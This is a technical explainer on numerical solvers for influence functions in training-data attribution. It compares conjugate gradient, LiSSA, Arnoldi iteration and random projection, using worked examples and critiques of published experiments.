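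### Stopping rules

Many stopping rules come from Hessian-free optimisation, which trains networks by using conjugate gradient to compute each update. In Martens and Sutskever's version, the solver stops when the last ten steps (or the last tenth of the run, if that is longer) account for less than 0.01% of the total decrease in φ. It also stops after 250 steps, a limit that runs consistently reached in the later part of training on one of their standard problems.

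In optimisation, stopping early often helped. The quadratic is only a local model of the training loss and becomes less accurate as x grows, so the actual loss was sometimes lowest long before φ stopped decreasing. An optimiser can evaluate the loss at several intermediate values of x and keep the best. Attribution has no equally fast test, because checking whether an early x gives better scores requires retraining models.

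A simpler rule is to stop when the residual is small. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), which needs a similar product for a different purpose, stops when the squared length of the residual is below 1% of the original vector's squared length, or after 20 steps. Its matrix is the identity plus a scaled Hessian term. If that term has no sizeable negative eigenvalues, every eigenvalue of the matrix is at least about 1, so a small residual guarantees a small error.

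The same rule can fail badly on an ill-conditioned matrix, because an error along a direction contributes to the residual in proportion to the curvature there. With a query gradient of (20, 1, 1) in the running example, the exact scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 10. After one step, the squared residual is 0.5% of its starting value, so the solver stops. It returns scores of 2.01, 0.010 and 0.0010, which rank C last instead of first.

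It is less clear how much this matters on real networks. Bae and colleagues found that solver error explained little of the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining. For most networks, solver error and linearisation error were at least ten times smaller than the other sources of mismatch. But the matrices were damped, which reduces the weight of the directions that converge last.

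### Negative curvature, noisy batches and repeated solves

Zhu and Cangelosi note that conjugate gradient assumes a positive-definite matrix and products computed over the full dataset. If H + λI has a negative eigenvalue, φ has no minimum. The solver can detect this only if it reaches a direction d with negative curvature, where dᵀw is negative. Suppose the third curvature in the running example is −0.01. The first two steps look normal and give x = (0.0099, 2.03, 2.05), close to the values for positive curvature. dᵀw turns negative only in step three, so a run limited to two steps would report a score of 0.21 for C without detecting the problem.

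The second assumption rules out using a fresh random batch for each product, which is the usual way to save computation. Directions that are conjugate for one batch's Hessian are not conjugate for the next one's. Suppose that a batch in step two of the original example gives the first curvature as 120 instead of 100, and that every other product is exact. Step three then gives (0.063, 1.99, 2.28) instead of (0.01, 1, 100), and C's score is 0.23 instead of 10. Martens and Sutskever report that conjugate gradient sometimes diverged when they changed batches between steps.

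They fix this by using one batch for the whole run. This restores conjugacy, but the solver then inverts that batch's curvature matrix, which may be a poor estimate of the full one. With a small batch, most eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are zero, so λ alone determines the result along most directions. Even with exact products, rounding errors gradually spoil conjugacy. Martens and Sutskever found that the results can differ noticeably from those of exact arithmetic after only 5 to 10 steps.

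Conjugate gradient also needs a new run for each query, because every search direction depends on q. In Hessian-free optimisation, successive solves are similar enough that each can start from the previous solution, but this does not help when queries are unrelated. Methods that factorise the curvature matrix, such as EK-FAC, compute the factors once and reuse them for every query.

### Comparison with stochastic solvers

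Stochastic solvers minimise the same quadratic but are designed to tolerate noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the Hessian of a single random example for each step. The stochastic variance-reduced gradient method (SVRG) also makes occasional full passes over the data and uses them to correct the noise in the single-example steps. Fisher and colleagues compare how many single-example Hessian-vector products each method needs to reach an error of ε. The formulas below omit constants and logarithmic factors, and s² is the noise in the SGD steps. The last column uses n = 50,000 and κ = 1,000,000.

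| Solver | Products needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | n√κ | 50 million |
| SGD | s²/ε + κ | 1 million, plus s²/ε |
| SVRG | n + κ | 1.05 million |
| Accelerated SVRG | n + √(nκ) | 0.27 million |

Conjugate gradient needs the fewest steps, but each one takes n products. The computation SGD needs does not depend on n, so it can give a rough answer before processing every example. High accuracy takes a lot of computation, though, because s²/ε grows quickly as ε shrinks.

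Fisher and colleagues also bound a second error, the difference between scores computed from n examples and scores computed from the whole population those examples came from. When this error is included, solving more accurately than the sample size justifies is wasted effort, and SVRG loses most of its advantage over SGD. Conjugate gradient still does worse than SVRG, by a factor of √κ. The second error matters to a statistician estimating a property of the population, but someone asking which documents in a particular training set influenced an output needs to consider only the first.

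The guarantees assume that the loss is convex and three times differentiable in the parameters, that it has a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian, and that the Hessian does not change too quickly nearby. Logistic regression can satisfy these conditions. Deep networks generally violate convexity, uniqueness and invertibility, and ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. Fisher and colleagues leave an extension to deep networks for future work. The conjugate gradient bound still holds for deep networks because it requires only a positive-definite matrix, and G + λI is one. If G has zero eigenvalues, the condition number of G + λI is the largest eigenvalue of G divided by λ, plus 1, so reducing λ by a factor of 100 multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 10.

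Fisher and colleagues nonetheless tested the solvers on two small language models, BART-base for question answering and DistilGPT-2 for text continuation. The Hessians had negative eigenvalues, so they added the smallest λ that kept φ from falling without limit during SGD runs. This doesn't prove that H + λI is positive definite, because φ may take many steps to fall noticeably along a direction of slightly negative curvature. Conjugate gradient takes about 50 steps in 50 passes over the data, and after that many passes its error was comparable to that of SGD and SVRG.

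This result is weak evidence about which solver is the most accurate. The reference scores came from 100 passes of SVRG on a larger sample, so the measured error includes the effect of sample size, which may hide differences between solvers. The training sets were also small, with at most 5,000 examples. In theory, the stochastic methods gain their advantage as n grows, because the computation per step increases with n for conjugate gradient but not for SGD.

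## How does LiSSA work, and how should its settings be chosen?

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) estimates an inverse-Hessian-vector product by summing many terms, computing each new term with one Hessian-vector product on a small random batch. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016) introduced it as an optimiser for convex problems, based on a new estimator of the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang used only the estimator to compute influence scores, and in attribution papers "LiSSA" usually refers to the estimator alone. Unlike conjugate gradient, it can use a fresh random batch at every step, but the user has to choose the step size, batch size, number of steps and number of repeats, and a poor choice can make the result meaningless.

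### From a geometric series to a recursion

For any number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

With a = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The same formula holds for a symmetric matrix A whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2, and is then called the Neumann series:

A⁻¹ = I + (I − A) + (I − A)² + …

The largest eigenvalue of a network's curvature matrix can be in the hundreds or thousands, so the solver first multiplies the matrix by a small step size η. Setting A = η(H + λI) and multiplying both sides by the query gradient q gives

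(1/η)(H + λI)⁻¹q = q + Mq + M²q + …, where M = I − η(H + λI).

The solver never computes powers of M. It starts from u₀ = q and repeats

uₜ = q + Muₜ₋₁ = q + uₜ₋₁ − η(H + λI)uₜ₋₁.

Each step takes one Hessian-vector product and adds one more term of the series.

Because of the factor 1/η, this common form of the recursion converges to the answer divided by the step size, as Wang and colleagues state. With η = 0.0002, every score comes out 5,000 times too large. The ranking of training examples for a query, and so the LDS, stays the same, but the predicted effect of removing an example would be wrong, and scores computed with different step sizes would not be comparable. The remedy is to multiply the result by η, or to use a scaled form of the recursion that converges to the IHVP itself:

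uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η[(H + λI)uₜ₋₁ − q].

The expression in square brackets is the gradient of φ, the quadratic that conjugate gradient minimises. LiSSA is therefore gradient descent on φ, or stochastic gradient descent when the batches are random. Convergence results for stochastic gradient descent apply to it directly.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η(σ + λ). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue. η is usually set to at most half that limit, which keeps every factor between 0 and 1.

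### A worked run

The run below applies LiSSA to the running example, whose curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01, with η = 0.01, λ = 0 and exact Hessian-vector products. It starts the series from the query gradient and multiplies the result by η.

| Steps | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
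| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 9.93 |
| Exact | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

At step zero, the scores are the gradient dot products times 0.01. A's score is already exact because 0.01 is the ideal step size for a curvature of 100. After 1,000 steps, B's score has converged, but C's is only 0.95, far from its exact value of 10, and still ranks below B's. C overtakes B at about step 1,050 and needs about 46,000 steps to come within 1% of its exact score. Conjugate gradient solved the same problem in three steps.

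Koh and Liang recommend running the recursion until the estimate stabilises, but this test can mislead for flat directions. At step 1,000, C's score is only a tenth of its final value, yet it rises by less than 0.1% per step, so it could easily look stable. As with conjugate gradient, stopping there acts like using a larger damping constant.

Negative curvature is also hard to detect. If the third curvature were −0.01, the third factor would be 1.0001 and the series would never converge. Yet C's score after 1,000 steps would be 1.05, which is close to the 0.95 in the table. The exact inverse would give −10. Running LiSSA on the damped Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem.

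### Random batches and repeats

With exact products, 1,000 steps would need 1,000 passes over the training set. Koh and Liang instead draw one random training example at each step and use its Hessian in place of H. Because the draws are independent, the expected result of a run equals the result of the exact recursion after the same number of steps. A single run is noisy, so they average the results of several runs.

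One test of LiSSA used a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave influence scores that closely matched leave-one-out retraining, even though the solver made only 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of training examples. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential examples. A penalty on large weights kept every eigenvalue of the Hessian above zero, which made the solve easier than it would be for a deep network.

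Averaging over repeats reduces the noise but not the error from stopping early. In the running example, averaging any number of 1,000-step runs would still give C a score of about 0.95.

### Why an unbiased update can diverge

A stochastic solver can be correct on average even though every individual run gets worse. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, and each training example has a curvature of 100 along one parameter axis and zero along the rest. If the examples are spread evenly over the axes, the average curvature is 1 along every axis. With λ = 0, the usual step size is then also 1, so a solver using exact Hessian-vector products would reach the answer in one step.

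Now suppose each step uses a single random example. Along any given axis, the example has no curvature 99% of the time, and the error stays the same. The other 1% of the time, the step multiplies the error by 1 − 100 = −99. The average factor is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0,

which is the same as with exact products. But the average squared factor is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,801 = 99,

so the average squared error grows 99-fold at every step. The average over infinitely many runs is right only because enormous positive and negative errors cancel. A handful of repeats can't achieve that cancellation.

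Either a larger batch or a smaller step size fixes this. Averaging b examples divides the squared factor by b here, so the error shrinks once the batch has at least 100 examples. With η = 0.01, each step either removes the error along an axis or leaves it unchanged, so a batch of one is safe, but the solver needs hundreds of steps instead of one.

Koh and Liang rely mainly on the smaller step. They assume the loss has been scaled down until no single example's Hessian has an eigenvalue above 1. This scaling can sometimes be calculated for linear models with bounded inputs. Otherwise they tune it until the series converges, and they suggest batches of several examples for extra stability on non-convex models.

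### Choosing settings from the trace and the largest eigenvalue

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, work out how large a batch must be for the larger step size to be safe. They write G̃ for the Gauss-Newton matrix of a random batch and prove that the solver converges, up to some remaining noise, if every eigenvalue of

(I − η(G + λI))² + η²(E[G̃²] − G²)

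is below 1, where E denotes the average over batches. The first term is the squared factor that exact products would give. The second is the extra variance from random batches, which is never negative and falls as the batch grows.

This condition is hard to check on a real network. Klochkov and Liu therefore assume that the variance term E[G̃²] − G² is at most (C/b)·Tr(G)·G, where b is the batch size, Tr(G) is the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues, and C is a constant somewhat larger than 1. Three rules follow:

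- The step size should be η = 1/(σ_max + λ).
- The batch size should be at least C·Tr(G)/σ_max.
- The number of steps should be a small multiple of 1/(ηλ).

The batch size depends on this ratio because the trace measures the curvature of individual examples, while σ_max measures the curvature of their average. For the usual losses, the trace equals the average squared length of a training gradient when the labels are drawn from the model. If the examples' losses curve along many directions, the trace is much larger than σ_max, and a step size based on the average is far too large for a single example. The ratio is 100 in the 100-parameter example. It is 101.01/100 in the running example, so a batch of three is enough with C = 2.

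The number of steps LiSSA needs depends on the flattest directions. Where the curvature is zero, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so after 2/(ηλ) steps about 14% of the original error remains.

More steps do not remove all the error. Once the solver has converged, u keeps fluctuating around the answer because each batch gives a slightly different product. Using a larger batch or averaging over repeats reduces this sampling error.

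The assumption about the variance is plausible but not guaranteed. Klochkov and Liu derive it for independently drawn examples whose gradients follow a certain symmetric distribution. For text, where a batch contains whole sequences, they also assume that the gradients of different tokens in a sequence are mostly uncorrelated. In their tests on two image classifiers and a language model, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to batch size. In their derivation, C grows when a few examples have much larger gradients than the rest, so their value of 2 may be too small for some datasets.

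### Estimating the two quantities

Both quantities can be estimated without forming the matrix. The trace is the average of zᵀGz over random vectors z whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the running example, zᵀGz equals 100z₁² + z₂² + 0.01z₃², which averages 101.01. Klochkov and Liu estimate the trace by averaging 1,600 such values. Computing each value requires only forward passes, because zᵀGz depends on z only through the change z causes in the network's outputs.

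Klochkov and Liu estimate the largest eigenvalue with random sketching, a method from Swartworth and Woodruff. It multiplies G on both sides by a random matrix Φ to get a much smaller matrix, ΦGΦᵀ, whose eigenvalues ordinary software can compute. The many small eigenvalues of G add about Tr(G)/d to the largest eigenvalue of the small matrix, where d is the number of rows in Φ, so the method subtracts that amount. Each row of Φ is as long as the parameter vector, so storing thousands of rows would take as much memory as thousands of copies of the model. Klochkov and Liu avoid this by regenerating the entries from a random seed whenever they need them.

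The sketch requires one Hessian-vector product per row. They suggest 5,000 rows, which takes more products than a single LiSSA run in any of their recommended settings. But the estimate depends only on the model and its training data, so the same sketch can be reused for every query.

To multiply G by a vector u, they replace the forward derivative with a finite difference, moving the weights by 0.01u in both directions and comparing the network's outputs. Each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass, which allowed them to run LiSSA for 7-billion-parameter language models on four A100 GPUs.

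### Recommended settings for five models

The table gives the settings that Klochkov and Liu recommend for two ImageNet-trained ResNets and three language models. They assume C = 2 and λ = 5 and use 2/(ηλ) steps, with some rounding. The ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue is calculated from their estimates. Batch sizes are in images for the ResNets and in tokens for the language models.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Trace / largest eigenvalue | Maximum step size | Minimum batch size | Minimum steps |
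|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 54 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 43 | 0.002 | 5 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 15 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 25 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 102 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

The batch sizes are small. For the language models, even 200 tokens is less than a typical context, so one sequence per step is enough. A whole LiSSA run on ResNet-18 processes 15,000 images, about 1% of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Conjugate gradient with exact products would need all 1.2 million for a single step.

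The ResNet figures may be unreliable. The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a mistake, because the rule gives about 87. Klochkov and Liu also estimate the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For ResNet-18 it is 25,500, while the trace is only about 14,500. The Frobenius norm of a matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot exceed its trace, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

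The sketched eigenvalue for OPT may be too high. In a separate experiment with λ = 5, Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on OPT with a step size of 0.003, three times their recommended maximum. If the largest eigenvalue were 780, the recursion would diverge at any step size above about 0.0025. Yet the scores looked sensible, since sentences consistently scored as more similar to their own paraphrases than to unrelated sentences. If the eigenvalue is an overestimate, the recommended step size is safe but makes LiSSA converge more slowly than necessary.

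The step counts are small largely because λ = 5, a value Klochkov and Liu chose for demonstration. With λ = 0.01, the same formula gives 54,000 steps for ResNet-18 and 1.1 million for Mistral. In the running example, λ = 5 reduces the number of steps needed to 42, but it also lowers C's exact score from 10 to 0.02. Klochkov and Liu conclude that LiSSA is feasible for large models if the damping constant is large enough.

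### The ImageNet check

Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA with the PBRF, which reweights one training example and fine-tunes the model while keeping its predictions and weights close to their current values. For each of two ResNets and each of 25 random training images, they computed an IHVP with the recommended settings and used it to score 500 test images. They then fine-tuned the network with an extra weight of 10⁻⁸ on the training image and compared the resulting changes with the scores.

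The two methods agreed closely for some training images. For others, both gave values too close to zero to compare, and for the rest, both gave large values that did not match. One LiSSA run on ResNet-50 also ended in a numerical overflow, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to an unusually large gradient.

The close matches show that the linearised problem describes the fine-tuned network well for those images, but they are weaker evidence that the solver had converged. Near the current weights, stochastic gradient descent on the PBRF objective follows almost the same recursion as LiSSA, and Klochkov and Liu used the same step size, batch size and number of steps for both. If 150 steps were too few, both methods would stop short of convergence by a similar amount and still agree.

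Klochkov and Liu suggest that the mismatches occur because fine-tuning moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. That would be surprising with a weight of only 10⁻⁸, unless the fine-tuning was unstable. The finite difference could also be the cause. It moves the weights by 0.01u regardless of the length of u, so when a training image has a very long gradient, the step may be too large to approximate a derivative. This would mainly affect images with large scores, and it could also explain the overflow.

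### Is LiSSA unreliable in deep networks?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, argue that stochastic solvers such as LiSSA are inaccurate, especially in deep networks, and that this contributes to poor influence scores. Their direct evidence comes from small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, for which they could invert the exact Hessian. LiSSA's scores had only a marginally lower rank correlation with retraining than those from the exact inverse, though the difference was larger in deeper networks. They had no exact inverse for the larger networks, so poor agreement with retraining there could come from the solver or from the influence function itself.

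The settings may explain why the solver did worse as depth increased. Basu and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises with depth, so a step size that works for a shallow network can be too large for a deep one. Even with the right step size, the number of steps for a fixed λ has to grow roughly in proportion to that eigenvalue. Basu and colleagues treat the scaling and damping as hyperparameters to tune, but the scores don't quickly show whether these settings are good.

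The solver's own objective φ does help in choosing a step size, and Wang and colleagues used it to choose among six values from 1 down to 0.00001. The best was 1 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 0.1 for one trained on images of clothing, and 0.01 for a convolutional network trained on small photographs. The LDS was very sensitive to the choice, so a default step size copied from one model to another is likely to fail.

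Wang and colleagues also note that LiSSA has sometimes done worse than the gradient dot product in published comparisons. In implementations that start from the query gradient, the gradient dot product is the score before LiSSA's first step. Poor settings are a likely cause of those results, since a more accurate solve usually improved the LDS in Wang and colleagues' experiments with ASTRA, a preconditioned version of LiSSA.

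### Small batches and more repeats

*FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) gives different advice about batch size. It recommends a very small batch, a moderate number of steps and more repeats, because separate GPUs can run the repeats in parallel. This differs from what it describes as the common practice, a single repeat with the largest batch that fits on the GPU. The experiments used a batch of one, 1,000 to 2,000 steps and up to four repeats on the language model BERT, fine-tuned on about 390,000 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Freezing the lower layers left 14.7 million trainable parameters.

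These settings made the solve much faster. On a single GPU, finding the most influential of 1,000 candidate training examples for a query took 10.9 minutes with the original settings and 3.1 minutes with the new ones. With 10,000 candidates, the times were 14.7 and 6.6 minutes. These timings imply that the solve time fell from about 10.5 minutes to about 2.7. Four GPUs reduced the total for 1,000 candidates to 1.5 minutes.

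Most of the reported speedup of about 80 times comes from scoring fewer training examples. Searching the full training set took over two hours, so Guo and colleagues score only a shortlist of examples whose internal representations are closest to the query's. This misses many influential examples. A shortlist of 50,000 contained close to 60% of the most influential ones, and one of 5,000 contained about 20%.

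The evidence that small batches preserve accuracy is limited. Guo and colleagues compared runs of up to 1,300 steps and measured the solver's error as the distance from the result of their most compute-intensive configuration. This method can't detect an error that all the runs share. In the running example, C's score is 0.95 after 1,000 steps and 1.22 after 1,300, so the shorter run would appear 22% too low when it is 90% too low. The rank correlation of 99.5% between their fast and full scores has the same limitation.

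They also retrained the model after removing up to 100 highly ranked examples. The loss on the query generally rose when they removed examples scored as helpful and fell when they removed those scored as harmful. The fast and full scores did about equally well, and both generally did better than random selection. This shows that the scores contain information about which examples affect the loss, though the test covered only ten queries and didn't check the ranking in detail.

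Klochkov and Liu tested whether averaging repeated runs can make up for a small batch. On ResNet-18, they compared one run with a batch of 100 against the average of ten runs with a batch of 10, so both processed the same number of images per step. The scores settled sooner with a batch of 100 or 200 than with the ten averaged runs.

The two recommendations are compatible if the step size changes with the batch size. A batch of one is safe when the step size is small enough for the most sharply curved individual example, as in Koh and Liang's version, but the solver then needs more steps. In the 100-parameter example, a batch of one with η = 0.01 needs a few hundred steps, while a batch of 200 with η = 1 needs fewer than ten. The larger batch processes more examples in total, but a GPU can process the examples within each batch in parallel, whereas the steps have to run one after another.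 Repeats can also run in parallel, but extra repeats can't make up for too few steps. By Klochkov and Liu's formula, 2,000 steps are enough only if ηλ is at least 0.001, so a smaller step size requires a proportionally larger damping constant or a longer run.

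## What do Arnoldi and other low-rank methods keep, and what do they discard?

Conjugate gradient and LiSSA start again for every query, but a low-rank method analyses the curvature matrix only once. It finds a small set of directions in parameter space, records the curvature along them, and ignores or simplifies the rest, so each later score takes only a short dot product. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2022) does this with Arnoldi iteration, an eigenvalue method from 1951. The method keeps the directions of highest curvature. The inverse Hessian gives those directions the least weight, so the method may discard the part of the score that matters most.

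### Arnoldi iteration step by step

Multiplying a random vector by H again and again turns it towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, because each multiplication stretches that component the most. Arnoldi iteration keeps all the intermediate vectors and extracts many eigenvectors from them:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. This is the first basis vector.
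2. Multiply the newest basis vector by H, which takes one Hessian-vector product.
3. Subtract the result's components along all earlier basis vectors, and record their sizes in a small matrix A. Scale the remainder to length 1 to get the next basis vector.
4. After n rounds of steps 2 and 3, diagonalise A, which describes how H acts within the space that the basis vectors span.
5. Keep the k eigenvalues of A that are largest in absolute value, convert their eigenvectors back into directions in parameter space, and store them.

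Schioppa and colleagues used 200 rounds. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) notes that A is then only 200 by 200, so ordinary software can diagonalise it. Each Hessian-vector product used a random batch of 512 examples, and repeating one run with the full dataset gave almost identical results.

To score a training example, the method takes the dot products of its gradient and the test example's gradient with the k stored eigenvectors, which reduces each gradient to k numbers. It then divides each number in one set by the corresponding eigenvalue and takes the dot product with the other set. Each of the k numbers is the slope of the loss along an eigenvector, so a forward pass can compute it without storing the gradient. With k = 10, the reduced gradients of 100 million training examples would fit in four gigabytes.

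In the running example, suppose the random vector is (1, 1, 1), scaled to length 1. With two basis vectors, the eigenvalues of A are 99.995 and 0.50. The larger is close to the true value of 100, but the smaller is a blend of the curvatures 1 and 0.01. With a third basis vector, the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01. Large eigenvalues converge first, as in conjugate gradient, so the method runs 200 rounds to obtain 10 or 100 reliable eigenvectors.

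Keeping the top two directions gives an IHVP of (0.01, 1, 0) and scores of 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. C, which has the largest exact score, now ranks last. Stopping conjugate gradient or LiSSA early also shrinks C's score, but running them for longer restores it. With the low-rank method, C's score stays at zero until k, the number of directions kept, increases.

Selecting eigenvalues by absolute value drops those nearest zero, so no denominator is tiny and the method needs no damping constant. But it keeps large negative eigenvalues, which reverse the sign of their directions' contributions. When Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier with 300 million parameters, negative eigenvalues made up 7% of the total magnitude of the top 100. The researchers kept only the positive ones for that model.

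### The argument for keeping high-curvature directions

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the largest eigenvalues of H correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so the method keeps the terms with the least influence on the score. Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice using the quadratic φ that conjugate gradient minimises. An error of size e along an eigenvector with curvature σ raises φ by ½σe², so the same size of error raises φ less where the curvature is low.

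But the size of the error depends on which direction is discarded, because discarding a direction removes the IHVP's whole component along it. This component tends to be large where the curvature is low. In the running example, discarding the third direction creates an error of 100 and raises φ by 50, while discarding the first creates an error of 0.01 and raises φ by 0.005. The method discards the third, which is the worst choice by its own criterion.

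Noise is a better argument for discarding flat directions. Random batches give a noisy estimate of H, and Schioppa and colleagues show that if the noise is equally strong in every direction, the variance of the IHVP along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/σ². Setting a component to zero may be better than keeping an estimate that is mostly noise. The assumption of equal noise is doubtful, though. Klochkov and Liu assume that batch noise in the Gauss-Newton matrix weakens as the curvature falls. Under their assumption, the variance grows no faster than 1/σ, so flat directions are still the noisiest, but by a smaller margin.

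Running Arnoldi iteration on H⁻¹ instead of H keeps the directions of lowest curvature. An appendix to the 2021 version of *Scaling Up Influence Functions* tests this on a digit classifier, using 50 steps of LiSSA for each product with H⁻¹. The results were mixed, although the textbook reports that this worked worse. It found mislabelled digits more accurately than the standard method with 10 directions but did no better with 100, and it was about 50 times slower. Fifty steps of LiSSA are too few to resolve very flat directions, so the test is weak evidence about them.

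### Speed, and the search for mislabelled examples

Most of the evidence for Arnoldi influence comes from tests of how well it finds training examples with deliberately corrupted labels. Schioppa and colleagues rank examples by self-influence, gᵀH⁻¹g, which is a training example's influence score for its own loss. They measure success by average precision, which is 100 if every corrupted example ranks above every clean one and roughly equals the percentage of corrupted examples if the ranking is random. The table compares Arnoldi with a random projection that ignores curvature and approximates the gradient dot product. Both methods use 10 directions and all the model's parameters.

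| Task | Model | Corrupted examples | Arnoldi | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network, 800,000 parameters | 20% | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| German–English translation | Transformer | 6% | 47.8 | 31.3 |
| Small photographs | Vision Transformer, 300 million parameters | 10% | 57.0 | 59.0 |

Curvature clearly helped only in translation. On the digits, Arnoldi with 100 directions scored 92.9, while the squared length of the gradient, which uses no curvature, scored 94.0. TracIn, which averages gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training, scored 98.7. On the photographs, Arnoldi's best setting scored highest, and Schioppa and colleagues describe Arnoldi as the winner by a small margin, but random projection was ahead in four of the six comparisons they report.

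In the digit test, gradient length alone can identify a mislabelled example, because a model usually has a high loss on such an example and its gradient is therefore long. A method can do well on this test while getting most of the curvature wrong. On the same test, with a network of about 3,000 parameters, Arnoldi with enough directions beat the exact inverse. This result favours discarding flat directions, and Schioppa and colleagues suggest that eigenvalues close to zero had distorted the exact scores.

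They also used self-influence to clean 100 million sentence pairs crawled from the web, training a new translation model on the 10% with the lowest scores. The model scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.8 for a model trained on all the data and 22.6 for one trained on data cleaned with simple rules. Random projection reached 28.6, so curvature accounts for about two of the thirteen points gained over unfiltered data.

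Arnoldi is much faster than LiSSA, but the size of the speed-up depends on whether the time spent finding eigenvectors is included. On the digits, LiSSA took 4,900 seconds to compute the self-influence scores, while Arnoldi took 0.2 seconds with 10 directions and 1.9 with 100. The reported speed-up of three to four orders of magnitude is based on these times, which exclude the 353 seconds Arnoldi first needed to find its eigenvectors. With that time included, Arnoldi was about 14 times faster than LiSSA and slower than TracIn, which took 42 seconds with ten checkpoints. The larger speed-up therefore applies only when many scores share the same eigenvectors. Self-influence is also LiSSA's worst case, because every training example needs its own solve.

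Finding the eigenvectors only has to be done once, and took 139 minutes for the translation model and 15 hours for the largest image classifier. Memory is a tighter limit, because the basis contains 200 vectors as long as the parameter vector. For 300 million parameters at four bytes each, that is 240 gigabytes, and Schioppa and colleagues had to move the vectors off the accelerator as they computed them. Using fewer layers saves memory but can discard too much. In translation, restricting Arnoldi to the last three decoder layers cut its average precision from 47.8 to 28.1.

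The LDS is a more demanding test than finding mislabeled examples, because it requires predicting how retrained models behave. Park and colleagues included an Arnoldi variant in their benchmark of image classifiers and a BERT language model. All the influence-function methods did much worse than their own method, TRAK. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding flat directions, because TRAK also averages over several trained models.

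### Random projection

TRAK compresses gradients without looking for eigenvectors. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with k rows, which reduces it to k numbers, and then inverts a k-by-k curvature matrix built from the compressed gradients. Apart from some reweighting, the score for one model is

(Pq)ᵀ(PGPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg).

The projection restricts the solution to a random k-dimensional subspace. Each row of P mixes all the parameters, so the projection doesn't selectively remove any range of curvature. The table shows this for the running example with k = 2 and two possible draws of P.

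| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Top two eigenvectors | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Random rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.002 |

The error from a random projection depends on the draw. One draw preserves C's score and ruins B's, and the other does the reverse. Keeping the top eigenvectors, by contrast, always puts the error in the flattest directions.

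Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections roughly preserve dot products between vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma doesn't cover inverting the projected matrix. They prove that, without damping, a projection to k dimensions preserves all scores between gradients in the curvature matrix's range only if k is at least the matrix's rank (its number of non-zero eigenvalues). If k is smaller, no guarantee on the relative error is possible. In a large network the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so a dataset of a million examples would need a projection to about a million dimensions.

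Damping reduces the necessary size, which then depends on the effective dimension, Σ σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ). This sum counts a direction fully if its curvature σᵢ is far above λ and hardly at all if it is far below. In the running example, the effective dimension falls from 3 with no damping to 1.5 with λ = 1.

A query gradient may have a component along directions where the curvature matrix G has an eigenvalue of zero. If G is the empirical Fisher, the training gradients have no such component, so the query's component cannot affect the exact score. Hu and colleagues show that projection mixes it into the other components, which adds a further error that shrinks only as 1/√k.

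These are worst-case results, and smaller projections can work in practice. When Wang and colleagues ran TRAK on a convolutional network trained on 3,072 images, they tried eight projection sizes from 128 to 20,480, and 512 worked best.

### Projecting each layer from both sides

For large models, even the random matrix takes too much memory. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 dimensions would need a matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, reduces this to about one gigabyte. The gradient of a linear layer is a sum, over tokens, of products between the layer's input and the gradient at its output. LoGra projects the inputs and the output gradients separately and multiplies the projected vectors, so it never forms the full gradient.

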